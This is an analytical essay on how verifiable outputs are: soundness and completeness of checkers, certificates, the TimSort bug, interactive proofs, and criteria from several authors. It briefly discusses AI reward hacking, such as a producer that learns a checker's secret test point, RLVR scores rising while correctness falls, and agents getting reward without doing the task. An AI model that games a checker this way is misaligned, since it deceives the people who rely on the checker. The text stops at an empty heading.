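# Dimensions for grading how verifiable a domain's outputs are

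## What it means to check an output

A piece of work is verifiable to the degree that people can tell whether it is right without taking the maker's word for it. A computer can check in seconds a formal proof, which is written in a logical language and leaves no step to the reader. Advice on housing policy may not be tested for years, and then the test consists largely of other people's opinions. Software, company accounts, laboratory results and legal briefs probably fall somewhere in between.

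"Somewhere between" assumes a single scale, with proof at the top and open judgement at the bottom. The properties that make a check good include how rarely it errs, how much of the work it examines, what it costs, how long it takes, and who can carry it out. A single scale exists only if these properties improve and worsen together across domains. One domain dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one, which makes the two easy to rank. But neither domain may dominate, since checks in one might be fast and cheap but miss most of what matters, while checks in the other are thorough but take ten years. Finding out whether the properties do move together requires exact names for them, and a program that sorts a list is enough to introduce nearly all of them.

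### A program that sorts a list

Someone gives a program the list 3, 1, 2 and wants the numbers in ascending order. The program is the producer, a term that also covers a person or an AI system that makes something for others to check. The list it returns is the output. The specification is the stated condition that a correct output must meet. For sorting, *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* (Namjoshi and Zuck, 2025) gives a specification with two parts: no number is smaller than the one before it, and the output is a permutation of the input, meaning it contains the same numbers, each as often as before. Without the second part, an empty list would pass. A checker is any procedure, program or person that accepts or rejects an output.

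The goal is what the user needs, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Suppose a teacher sorts pupils by mark and needs pupils with equal marks to stay in alphabetical order. The two-part specification doesn't cover that. *Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook series *Software Foundations*, has the reader prove that a sorting program meets this same specification. It then warns that no proof can show that the specification is the right one, because the requirement starts as an informal idea in someone's mind. The chapter's partial remedy is to state the specification in two different ways and prove them equivalent, which would catch a slip in the wording but not a requirement missing from both versions, such as the teacher's rule for equal marks.

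Checking the order is easy because the checker only compares each number with the next, which takes N − 1 comparisons for N numbers. Checking that the output is a permutation of the input is harder, and Namjoshi and Zuck call it essentially as difficult as sorting. Their solution is to have the producer supply extra information, called a certificate. For sorting, the certificate is a list of positions that records where in the input each output number came from. With input 3, 1, 2 and output 1, 2, 3, the certificate is 2, 3, 1, since the 1 was second in the input, the 2 third and the 3 first. The checker looks up each position, confirms that the numbers match, and ticks the position off, rejecting the output if that position already has a tick. Without the ticks, a producer could return 1, 1, 1 with the certificate 2, 2, 2 and pass the order test and every look-up. The whole check takes time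 proportional to the length of the list, and the checker is so short that Namjoshi and Zuck could formally verify it.

UC Davis' *Lecture 11*, from a computer science course, uses randomness instead of the certificate to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. It turns the input into the polynomial P(x) = (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N), turns the output into Q(x) the same way, and compares the two at randomly chosen values of x. If the input and output contain the same numbers, P and Q agree everywhere. Otherwise, they can agree at N − 1 points at most. For the input 3, 1, 2 and the wrong output 1, 1, 3, the value x = 5 exposes the error because P(5) = 24 and Q(5) = 32, while x = 1 and x = 3 miss it because both polynomials equal zero there.

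### The two errors

A checker makes a false acceptance when it accepts an output that violates the specification, and a false rejection when it rejects an output that meets the specification. It is sound if it makes no or very few false acceptances, and complete if it makes no or very few false rejections. Neither property is useful without the other, since a checker that never accepts anything is trivially sound, as Namjoshi and Zuck remark, and one that accepts everything is trivially complete.

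The polynomial test is complete but not quite sound. Only comparing neighbours is also complete, but badly unsound, since 1, 1, 1 passes. One-sided checks like this are common because people can often name a condition that every right answer must meet but can't say what would make an answer right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training language models, is about how to use such checks, given that a failure is good evidence of a bad answer but a pass is only weak evidence of a good one.

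False rejections tend to have more mundane causes. A checker that compares the output with an answer key character by character will reject "1 2 3" if the key has commas between the numbers. Checkers for language models' answers therefore extract the final answer and put it in a standard form before comparing it with the key, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes. Requiring a certificate can also cause false rejections, because a correctly sorted list fails if its certificate is garbled.

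An error rate measured on ordinary outputs may not hold for a producer that looks for ways to pass. Worst-case soundness is a bound on false acceptance that holds whatever the producer does. The certificate checker is fully sound in this sense because no certificate can make it accept a wrong list. The polynomial test is sound only while x stays secret. A producer that knew x would be 5 could return the wrong list −1, 1, 4 and pass, because Q(5) would be 24, the expected value.

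### When "sound" and "complete" change places

Some sources swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". *Trusting the Verifier*, a seminar page from TPTP, a project that supplies test problems for automated theorem provers, calls a verifier complete if it finds every fault and sound if it finds only faults. It adds that completeness is more important for verifiers, while soundness is more important for theorem provers. *Motivation for Verifying Derivations*, from the same seminar, keeps the ordinary sense for provers and calls a prover unsound if it falsely reports that a conclusion follows. SEI, the software engineering institute behind the CERT coding standards, also uses the swapped meanings for tools that scan code for faults.

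This is not carelessness. Soundness, as Smaragdakis explains in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, means that whatever an analysis claims is true, so everything depends on what it claims. A tool that certifies programs as free of errors is sound if it lets no error by. A tool that reports bugs is sound if every bug it reports is real. The two are mirror images, and in his phrase "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". His use of "verifier" is itself the opposite of TPTP's. "False positive" and "false negative" flip in the same way:

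| What the checker does | If its claim is "this output is right" | If its claim is "this output has a fault" |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a wrongly sorted list | Unsound; false positive | Incomplete; false negative |
| Fails a correctly sorted list | Incomplete; false negative | Unsound; false positive |

"False acceptance" and "false rejection" are preferable because they mean the same thing under either convention. NIST's *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, the American standards institute's rules for a comparison of code-scanning tools, uses a third definition of soundness. It calls a tool sound if every finding it gives is correct, whether the finding is "buggy" or "not buggy". A tool that gives no finding on some piece of code is incomplete but can still be sound. Allowing for no finding is useful because many real checkers can decline to give a verdict.

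Bertrand Meyer argues in Communications of the ACM that false rejections (false alarms) can in practice be almost as bad as false acceptances (missed violations), though he grants that missed violations are the ones that cause catastrophes. One reason, according to SEI, is that users ignore a tool after too many false alarms and then miss the real faults too.

### What else varies

Soundness and completeness concern only the specification. Coverage is the share of the goal that the specification and its check examine, and they leave out the teacher's rule about equal marks. Checking cost is the labour, computation and money that one check uses. Checking a million numbers by comparing neighbours takes 999,999 comparisons, which is very little work for a modern computer. Feedback delay is the time that must pass before a check can produce a result, no matter how much anyone spends. For marks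 already on paper, there is almost no delay. If the task is to sort shops by next year's takings, nobody can check the order until next year is over.

Public verifiability means that anyone can run the check, without special expertise, secret information or permission. Anyone can check whether the list 3, 1, 2 has been sorted correctly, but only people with access can check a list of confidential salaries, although the arithmetic is the same. Locality means that a checker can judge an output in small parts, each without the rest. A thousand people could check the order of a long list by each comparing a few neighbouring numbers. They couldn't check this way that the sorted list contains the same numbers as the original, because no pair of neighbours shows whether a number is missing elsewhere. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same output,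 usually with a correction for chance. It is rarely an issue when sorting numbers, but it would be an immediate one when ranking job applicants by promise.

### A grade belongs to a domain and its checker

These properties all depend on the best available checker as well as on sorting itself. A new checker can change them, as the certificate changed how much work it takes to check a permutation.

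Another case is sorting programs, where the producer is a programmer and the output is the program. A sorting program has to meet its specification for every possible input, and nobody can test them all. Tim Peters wrote TimSort for Python in 2002. It also became the default sorting method in Java and Android, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, cloud services and phones that use it well into the billions. In 2013, their group at the Dutch research institute CWI and several partners tried to prove TimSort correct, but they couldn't because it contained a bug.

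TimSort finds stretches of a list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It stores the lengths of the runs in a small array, sized on the assumption that each run is longer than the next two together. The original code checked this condition only for the last three runs. For example, if the runs have lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, the program merges 25 with 20 because 25 is less than 20 + 30. This leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The program then stops merging because the last three runs satisfy the condition, even though 120 is less than 80 + 45. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) constructs inputs in which such violations accumulate until the array overflows and the program crashes. It also presents a repair that checks the last four runs, and proves that the repaired version is free of the bug.

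So the verdict on TimSort changed when the checker changed from everyday use to attempted proof. The proof also took much more effort. De Gouw and de Boer report more than two million steps of inference, thousands of them by hand. Choosing the "best available checker" therefore means weighing soundness against effort, since proof is sounder than testing but takes far more work. Certificates are a compromise. They take less work than proof but guarantee only the runs of a program that actually take place. For one 1,000-line component of a compiler (the software that turns source code into something a machine can execute), Namjoshi and Zuck cite more than a person-year of expert effort for the proof and three person-weeks for the certificates. Whether the weaker guarantee is good enough depends on what the user wants the component for.

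### Easy to check, or easier to check than to make

An output can be called easy to verify because checking it takes little effort, or because checking it takes much less effort than producing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (Wei, 2025) contrasts a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, with the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which often takes as much work to check as to compute. The sum is easy to verify only in the first sense, since any computer can check it instantly.

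Checking an output can also take longer than producing it. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and Wei's other example is a novel diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to test. Preparation can change the gap between the two. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to mark, though somebody had to produce the key first.

The effort of checking an output can be compared with different baselines. Manuel Blum, who began the theory of program checking in the late 1980s, required a checker's running time to become negligible compared with the program's as inputs grow. Namjoshi and Zuck object that this ties the standard to one particular program. They would count a certificate as efficient if making and checking it is simpler than checking the output without one against the specification.

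Some outputs seem much easier to check than to produce because the check covers only part of the goal. Wei says a large website such as Instagram takes a team years to build, but any layperson can quickly see that it works. A layperson can see that the pages load but not whether the site leaks passwords, and keeping passwords safe is also part of the goal.

### Why the grade matters

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it make many attempts at a task, scoring each one, and making the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaDev to write short sorting programs. Their checker ran each program on test lists and compared the results with the correct ones, and the score combined correctness with speed. AlphaDev found a program for sorting three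 numbers that had 17 instructions, while the best human version had 18, and one for sorting five numbers that had 42 instead of 46. It explored up to 12 million programs, far more than a person could have scored.

Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that older software automated what people could specify, while trained networks automate what people can verify. Wei makes much the same claim with his "verifier's law", which he breaks down into five properties of a task. Both assume the checker is good. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that when it is not, the score can rise during training while correctness falls.

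People who rely on work they could not have done themselves need a checker for the same reason. They may have only one output to judge rather than 12 million, and can perhaps wait a week and pay for the verdict, but they cannot redo the work themselves. Some outputs are still easy for them to check. Someone who can't write a sorting program can
 confirm that its output is in order by comparing each number with the next. But a person who could not write a legal brief can seldom tell whether its argument holds, and has to hire a second lawyer.

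## Published lists of what makes a task verifiable

Wei and Karpathy both predict that AI systems will make the fastest progress on verifiable tasks, so each explains what makes a task verifiable. Others have written accounts for people who build tests or decide which work to give to a machine. These accounts share vocabulary, but their criteria overlap less than that would suggest.

### What training needs

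Wei's verifier's law holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks "verifiable" down into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
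4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

His example of a problem with all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates candidate solutions and tests them, worked on this problem. A program can quickly confirm that the small hexagons don't overlap or stick out, and can rank solutions by the size of the outer hexagon.

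Wei calls the first property objective truth but defines it as agreement. People can agree and be wrong, as TimSort's users were for more than a decade. "Fast" combines checking cost with feedback delay, which are different because extra computers can shorten a run of tests but not the trial of a diet. The cost formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also combines them, since it multiplies wages by the delay before feedback. "Scalable" is about checking many outputs at once, not locality. A thousand teachers can mark a thousand essays in parallel even if none of them could judge a paragraph without the rest of its essay.

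The "low noise" criterion obscures the most, because it doesn't separate passing wrong solutions from failing right ones. Suppose a checker passes all 50 right solutions in a set of 100, along with 10 of the wrong ones. A second checker passes no wrong solutions but fails 10 right ones. Both checkers' verdicts have a correlation of about 0.82 with correctness, although the first checker is unsound and the second is incomplete. The correlation also doesn't limit how many wrong solutions the first checker will pass once a producer learns what the 10 wrong ones it passed had in common.

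Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties and that a benchmark without them would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because if hard-to-verify tasks rarely become popular benchmarks, the record contains too few of them to show that progress on them was slower.

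A small experiment in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* illustrates why the fifth property matters. The author asked 12 language models, released over about three years, to write code that reproduces an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. Each model made three attempts, and the author scored each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 fails when graded pass or fail, but the number of requirements met rises from GPT-3.5 onward. The author concludes that the task would have looked unverifiable in 2023 because the attempts were too poor for a check to tell apart. This is one task, with requirements the author chose. Still, a check that fails every attempt can be accurate and yet useless for training, because it never scores one attempt above another. A check's usefulness for training therefore depends partly on the producer, even when its accuracy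 doesn't.

Karpathy asks how far an AI system can practise a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that the system can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score any attempt. Resetting has little to do with checking. For example, anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, but engineers can't restore it for another attempt. "Rewardable" does concern checking, but it requires only an automatic score, which may be wrong.

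Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A video site can measure viewing time almost exactly for millions of viewers at once, and can use it to rank any two attempts at recommending a video. How much of the goal this measurement covers depends on whose goal it is. It covers the whole goal of a site owner who wants only viewing time, but much less of the goal of a viewer who hoped to learn some Spanish and be asleep by eleven.

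Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, follows Karpathy but turns verifiability into one number, v, from 0 to 1. It stands for the degree to which a machine can check an output automatically, and it feeds a deliberately simplified model of how much human effort AI-assisted work needs. If ν is the share of decisions that are new to the AI system, one of Liang's simulations gives the human effort per decision as

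ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

The first term is the effort spent on new decisions, which falls as the system uses automatic checks to correct itself. The second is human review, and the third is coordination. With ν at 0.3, raising v from 0 to 1 cuts the effort from 0.37 to 0.08.

The same v appears in both terms, though the two terms can need different values. Tests that catch half of all faults could help an AI system correct many of its own mistakes, so v should be fairly high in the first term. But a person who has to be certain would still need to review everything, so v should be close to zero in the second. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) also puts the method of verification on one scale, from deterministic checks to contested professional judgement, though only as one of eight dimensions.

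### Unclear goals and costly checks

A task can be hard to verify because the check is too expensive, takes years, needs an expert who can't be found, or leaves experts in disagreement. These tasks may have nothing else in common, so there is little reason to expect AI systems to learn them all at the same rate.

People also use "fuzzy" in two senses. It can mean that the goal is unclear, as with "make the office a nicer place to work", or that the goal is clear but it is hard to check whether anyone has met it, as with "halve the number of staff who leave within five years". A better specification helps with the office goal. The staff target is already well specified and can be checked after five years. Experts may still disagree after any reasonable wait, though, about whether one line of research is more promising than another.

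In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) separates the two problems in his advice to task writers for Terminal Bench, which tests how well AI agents do realistic work on the command line. As a rough test, he counts a task as well-specified if two experts could each write a checker from it, and any solution that passed one checker would also pass the other. He counts it as verifiable if a program would almost certainly reject incorrect solutions and accept correct ones. Unlike Wei's "low noise", this definition distinguishes false acceptances from false rejections.

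Bercovich traces many false rejections to task writers who build the checker backwards from their own solution. Such a checker rejects other correct approaches, or rejects a correct amount because it was written with a dollar sign. He recommends temporarily adding hints to the instructions, up to naming the method. If an agent that knows the method still can't pass, the task writer should examine the checker more closely. He also asks whether an agent could get the reward without doing the task, which is a question about worst-case soundness. He warns that instructions can be fully specified and still wrong, so even if the two experts' checkers agreed, that would not show that either one serves the goal.

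He also says a task's reviewer should be able to solve it and should have made a task before. An earlier version of Terminal Bench assigned reviewers at random. They had made tasks and could correct the details, but that doesn't fix a bad idea, and specialised-sounding work can fool a reviewer from outside the field. This advice is about who can review the checker, which a machine runs once it is written.

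Getting some of the best tasks that far took months of exchanges and well over forty hours of work between author and reviewer. That work isn't repeated each time the check runs, so a check that takes little effort to run can still have taken a lot to prepare. Bercovich also rejects any task with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun. His standards therefore describe a good automatic check in detail but give no way to compare tasks that lack one.

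### Does a determined answer mean a checkable one?

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, does cover subjective tasks, and replaces the checklist with a formula for how much the input settles about the right output. Suppose a law firm asks a language model for a letter. The firm might want any of eight equally likely versions: in English or French, formal or informal, with or without a joke at the end. Each choice is worth one bit of uncertainty, so the total uncertainty about the output Y, written H(Y), is three bits. The request X names only the language, which removes one bit, written I(X;Y). Majumdar calls the share removed the reliability ceiling:

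R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y) = 1/3

No model can exceed this ceiling, however large it is, because a model that sees only the request can't have more information about the right letter than the request contains. Majumdar splits what is missing into two parts:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The resolvable part, δ_r, is what more context could settle. The firm's earlier letters to the client show whether to be formal, so δ_r is 1/3 here. The subjective part, δ_u, has no fixed answer because it depends on the reader. If readers differ about the joke, δ_u is also 1/3. Showing the model the earlier letters raises the ceiling to 2/3, and no other context can raise it further.

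This gives three classes of task. Fully verifiable tasks have neither part missing, and Majumdar's examples are formal proofs, arithmetic and code with complete specifications. Ideally verifiable tasks lack only context. Medical diagnosis is an example, since more tests can help supply the missing context. Tasks with any subjective part, including creative writing and open-ended advice, are unverifiable.

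The formula doesn't justify these names. It measures whether the input determines the output, and an input can determine an output that nobody knows how to check. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer. Whether a computer program will ever stop depends only on the program and its input, yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly in every case. Both answers are determined, so Majumdar's scheme would put both questions in the same class as arithmetic. Majumdar concedes in an appendix that the mapping from input to output "may itself be computationally intractable". This is a large limitation, because people who ask whether something is verifiable mostly want to know whether anyone can carry out the check.

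Formal proofs raise the opposite difficulty. A theorem can have many proofs, so the statement doesn't determine which one a producer will give, but a computer can check any of them. Majumdar deals with the same problem in code by treating all programs that meet a specification as equivalent, such as those that pass a set of tests. But grouping outputs this way already requires a check. One of Wei's examples, the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", has thousands of right answers. Counting them all as one output requires knowing which names are right, which is what the check was meant to find out. If the tests for a program miss a bug, the same method counts faulty and correct programs as equivalent.

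Majumdar also proves that no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate if a task has a subjective part. The checker's only inputs are the request and the letter, so it returns the same verdict on the joke for every reader, and that verdict will be wrong for some of them. The argument is sound, but "unverifiable" is a strong word for such a task, since a checker could still reject every letter in the wrong language.

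*LLM verification* (2025) nearly reverses Majumdar's order, treating checking as easy where the ground truth is human judgement and hard where it is in the world. By that standard, a poem's appeal is easier to check than a diagnosis, because asking some readers takes an afternoon, while confirming the diagnosis may require surgery or a year's wait. Majumdar treats the diagnosis as ideally verifiable and the poem as not verifiable at all. The two views are compatible, since one concerns effort and the other concerns agreement, but anyone who wanted a single scale would have to choose between them.

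Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe R* directly, and uses benchmark scores as indirect evidence. On most writing benchmarks, the best models' scores have converged well below the maximum. On the mathematics benchmarks where their scores have converged, they are all close to perfect. These results fit the explanation that writing is partly subjective, but they also fit Wei's law, because developers can train a model against an exact checker for mathematics and have nothing comparable for writing.

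### The lists side by side

The table compares the four most detailed accounts across the dimensions on which checks differ. A dash means the account has no entry for that dimension.

| Dimension | Wei | Karpathy | Bercovich | Majumdar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Low noise | – | Verifiable: detects errors | Perfect accuracy impossible if δ_u is above zero |
| Completeness | Low noise | – | Verifiable: accepts correct solutions | As for soundness |
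| Worst-case soundness | – | – | Whether an agent can get the reward without doing the task | – |
| Coverage | Low noise, in part | – | Realistic and valuable, in part | – |
| Checking cost | Fast; scalable | Efficient; rewardable | A program must do the checking | Set aside |
| Feedback delay | Fast | Efficient, in part | – | – |
| Public verifiability | – | – | Who should review the task, but not who can check the output | – |
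| Locality | – | – | – | Whether a checker can judge the beginning without the rest |
| Inter-rater agreement | Objective truth | – | Well-specified | Subjective part, δ_u |
| No counterpart | Continuous reward | Resettable | Solvable; difficult; robust | Resolvable part, δ_r |

Liang's v doesn't appear because it would spread over several rows at once.

Wei and Karpathy concentrate on the resources and time a check takes, which makes sense for training. A week-long check on each of AlphaDev's millions of programs would have been useless, however accurate. Neither asks who can run the check, which also makes sense because the developer who trains the system runs it. Neither says much about coverage. Wei mentions that test cases "with ample coverage" make code quick to check, but he assumes the tests have that coverage.

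Wei's omission of worst-case soundness is harder to excuse, because he starts from the observation that people have managed to optimise virtually anything they could measure, and that includes a checker's mistakes. A task could have all five of his properties on ordinary outputs and lose the fourth, low noise, during training.

Bridge inspection scores poorly on Wei's and Karpathy's criteria because it is slow and needs an expert, and because nobody can reset the bridge for another attempt. Time spent watching videos, as a measure, scores very well on the same criteria. But a driver about to cross the bridge mainly needs to know how often inspectors pass bridges that later collapse.

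## Theory: soundness and completeness as separate properties

We can measure inspectors' false acceptances, the bridges they pass that later collapse, without learning how often they close bridges that would have stood.

For a checker that involves no chance, the definitions take one line each. Let R(x, y) mean that output y meets the specification for task x, and let V(x, y) = 1 mean that the checker accepts y. For every x and y:

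- Soundness: if V(x, y) = 1, then R(x, y).
- Completeness: if R(x, y), then V(x, y) = 1.

Soundness and completeness are converses, so either can hold without the other. A checker that rejects everything is sound because it never accepts a wrong output, and one that accepts everything is complete because it never rejects a right output.

### Tests and proofs of the same program

Two common ways to check a program each come close to one of these extremes. Unit tests run the program on a few inputs and compare the results with known answers. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives three tests for a sorting program: 1, 2, 3 must come back unchanged, an empty list must come back empty, and 3, 2, 2, 1 must come back as 1, 2, 2, 3. Every correct sorting program passes, so the tests are complete. They are not sound, because a program that only reverses a list when its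 first number is larger than its last also passes, and that program turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3.

Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets its specification for every permitted input. It is therefore sound only with respect to the specification. If a sorting specification left out the requirement that the output be a permutation of the input, Verus would accept a program that always returns an empty list.

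Verus isn't complete, because the programmer has to supply part of the proof. If a program has a loop, the programmer usually has to add a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats, such as "the numbers handled so far are in order". Verus rejects a correct sorting program if an invariant needed for the proof is missing.

This is a false rejection if the output is the program alone, but not if the output includes the proof, because the proof has a gap. Theorists who study proofs define completeness with the proof as part of the output. They require only that every true claim has some proof the checker will accept, not that the checker accepts every attempted proof.

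### Checkers that toss coins

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. The producer, called the prover, exchanges messages with a checker, called the verifier. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The verifier has limited time but can make random choices, so its verdict has a probability. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, define the two properties like this:

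- Completeness: there is a prover that can get the verifier to accept any true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim with probability above ε_s.

The completeness error ε_c and the soundness error ε_s are both at most 1/3. Completeness requires only one good prover, so a verifier can be complete even if a clumsy prover fails to establish something true. Soundness is a worst-case property because it has to hold against all provers.

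The standard example is a claim that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short certificate that would prove this in every case. The verifier picks one of the networks by a secret coin toss, scrambles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. In one round, the verifier therefore never rejects a true claim from a capable prover, and accepts a false one half the time. Over 24 rounds, each with a new coin toss, the probability of accepting a false claim falls to 2⁻²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million.

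Shu and colleagues use this protocol and five others in Merlin-Bench, a test of how well AI agents can act as provers. Five of the six protocols never reject a prover that follows a correct strategy. The sixth, which concerns how many different outputs a circuit can produce, rejects such a prover with probability below 10⁻¹⁰. The weakest soundness bound is e⁻¹⁶, about 1 in 9 million, and the strongest is below 2⁻⁵⁰. The protocol with the strongest bound checks a large sum by comparing polynomials at random points, like the polynomial test for sorting. The verifier draws these points from 2⁶¹ − 1 values, so if the prover cheats, the verifier is very unlikely to draw a point where the polynomials agree.

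A verifier can be complete in the theoretical sense and still reject most of what real producers send it. Every claim in the benchmark is true, so practically every rejection is due to the agent. The best agent passed only 24 of the 40 cases that used these six protocols, and the worst passed 3.

### When repetition helps

Suppose each run of a check accepts a wrong output with probability s and a right one with probability c, independently of the other runs. If an output has to pass all k runs, the chance of accepting a wrong output falls to sᵏ, but the chance of accepting a right one also falls, to cᵏ. With c = 0.9 and s = 0.1, three runs cut false acceptances from 10% to 0.1% but raise false rejections from 10% to 27%.

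Requiring two passes out of three improves both soundness and completeness, leaving an error rate of 2.8% for each. The circuit protocol in Merlin-Bench uses the same principle, requiring the prover to pass 64 of 128 independent challenges.

Repeating a check helps only if each run uses fresh randomness. The list-reversing program will pass the three unit tests above no matter how many times they are run, but it would soon fail if each run used new lists drawn at random.

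Many checkers fall between these cases. For example, a checker might always pass 4 of 100 wrong outputs because of a fixed blind spot, and have a 1 in 16 chance of passing each of the other 96 on any run. A single run would accept about 10 of the 100, so s appears to be 0.1. If the errors were independent across runs, requiring an output to pass three runs would let through an average of 0.1 wrong outputs. It would actually let through slightly more than 4, and requiring a hundred runs would still let through 4. An average error rate doesn't distinguish a small chance of error on every output from certain error on a few. The bounds for interactive proofs avoid this problem because they apply to each false claim separately.

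Using several different checkers doesn't guarantee that they are independent. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, were together worth only about two independent votes.

Repeating the attempt rather than the check raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer. If a producer submits 100 wrong answers, a checker that accepts each one with probability s = 0.01 has a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

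### How far to trust an accepted output

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 outputs are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 180 right outputs and 80 wrong ones, so an accepted output has a 180 in 260 chance of being right, or 69%. In general, if π is the share of outputs that are right, the chance is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)s)

The table keeps π at 0.2 and varies the checker.

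| Right outputs accepted (c) | Wrong outputs accepted (s) | Chance that an accepted output is right | Right outputs accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 180 |
| 100% | 10% | 71% | 200 |
| 90% | 1% | 96% | 180 |
| 50% | 1% | 93% | 100 |
| 1% | 1% | 20% | 2 |

Removing every false rejection raises trust by only two points, while removing nine in ten false acceptances raises it by 27. After the second change, cutting c from 90% to 50% loses 80 of the 180 right outputs but lowers trust by only three points. So trust depends mostly on soundness, while yield, the number of right outputs that get through, depends mostly on completeness.

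The last row shows why "mostly" is needed. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by c/s, so halving c lowers those odds as much as doubling s. Soundness matters more in practice because s can fall a hundredfold or a millionfold, whereas c can't rise above 1 and is rarely very low in useful checkers. But when c is as small as s, acceptance gives no information about whether the output is right.

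Completeness also affects how often a rejected output is right. With s at 1%, about 2% of rejected outputs are right if c is 90%, and about 11% if c is 50%. Wrong rejections may matter little to a user who can ask for another attempt, but a great deal to a job applicant whom the checker has rejected.

How much to trust an accepted output also depends on how often the producer is right. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right outputs (c = 0.9) and 1% of wrong ones (s = 0.01). An accepted output is then 96% likely to be right if a fifth of all outputs are right, but only 48% likely if 1 in 100 is. Accepted outputs therefore deserve less trust on harder problems, even if the checker's error rates stay the same.

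### The price of learning to be sound

Many checkers, including language models that grade reasoning, have to learn from examples what counts as correct. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) calculate how much harder this is if the checker must never accept an incorrect output while it is learning.

The learner starts with a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is perfect. In each round it sees a problem and a step-by-step solution, and has to name the first faulty step or say there is none. An expert then gives the correct answer. The learner makes a soundness mistake if it names a step too late or misses the fault altogether, and a completeness mistake if it names a step too early.

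A learner that is allowed to make both kinds of mistake can follow the majority of the rules that have survived so far. Whenever it errs, at least half of the surviving rules were also wrong, and it discards them. Starting with 1,024 rules, it can err at most 10 times before only the perfect rule remains. In general, a learner that starts with a set H of rules can err at most log₂|H| times.

A learner that must stay sound can accept a step only if every surviving rule accepts it. Each wrong rejection may eliminate only one rule, so the learner can make up to |H| − 1 mistakes, or 1,023 in this case. Some sets of rules force that many. Suppose each rule rejects a different solution and accepts all others. The learner then has to reject every solution until the expert confirms it is correct, and an adversary can show it 1,023 correct solutions in a row.

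Permission to make a single soundness mistake solves this case completely. The learner accepts everything until it goes wrong once, and that mistake identifies the perfect rule. For any set of rules, a learner that may make k soundness mistakes can keep its total number of mistakes to m or fewer, where m is the largest number for which

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ |H|

and C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For 1,024 rules, this gives 1,023 mistakes if k = 0, 44 if k = 1, 18 if k = 2 and 12 if k = 3. Most of the cost comes from insisting on no soundness mistakes at all.

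Even perfect soundness can require few mistakes, though. Balcan and colleagues use the example of a river-crossing puzzle, in which a farmer has to ferry goods across without leaving the wrong things together. Each rule is a set of permitted moves, so 10 possible moves give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. A learner that accepts only the moves it already knows to be permitted is always sound. Each time it wrongly rejects a solution, it learns a new permitted move, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. The limit is this low because approving one solution reveals something about many others, whereas it reveals nothing about the others in the set where each rule rejects a different solution.

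Balcan and colleagues then use the learned checker to filter a weak producer's work step by step, asking for another attempt after each rejection and answering "I don't know" if the attempts run out. The chance of a wrong solution is at most ε_s, which depends only on the checker's soundness mistakes. The chance of "I don't know" depends on both soundness and completeness mistakes, and on how many problems the producer cannot solve. These results prove the same division between trust and yield, assuming that one of the candidate rules is perfect and that the expert never errs.

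False rejections can lead to false acceptances, which complicates the division between soundness and completeness. Balcan and colleagues construct a producer that starts offering a particular wrong step only after the checker has rejected a right one. A perfect checker never rejects a right step, so its transcripts never contain that wrong step, and a checker trained only on them has not learned to reject it. To avoid this, the checker needs corrections on its own mistakes.

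### Training on noisy verdicts

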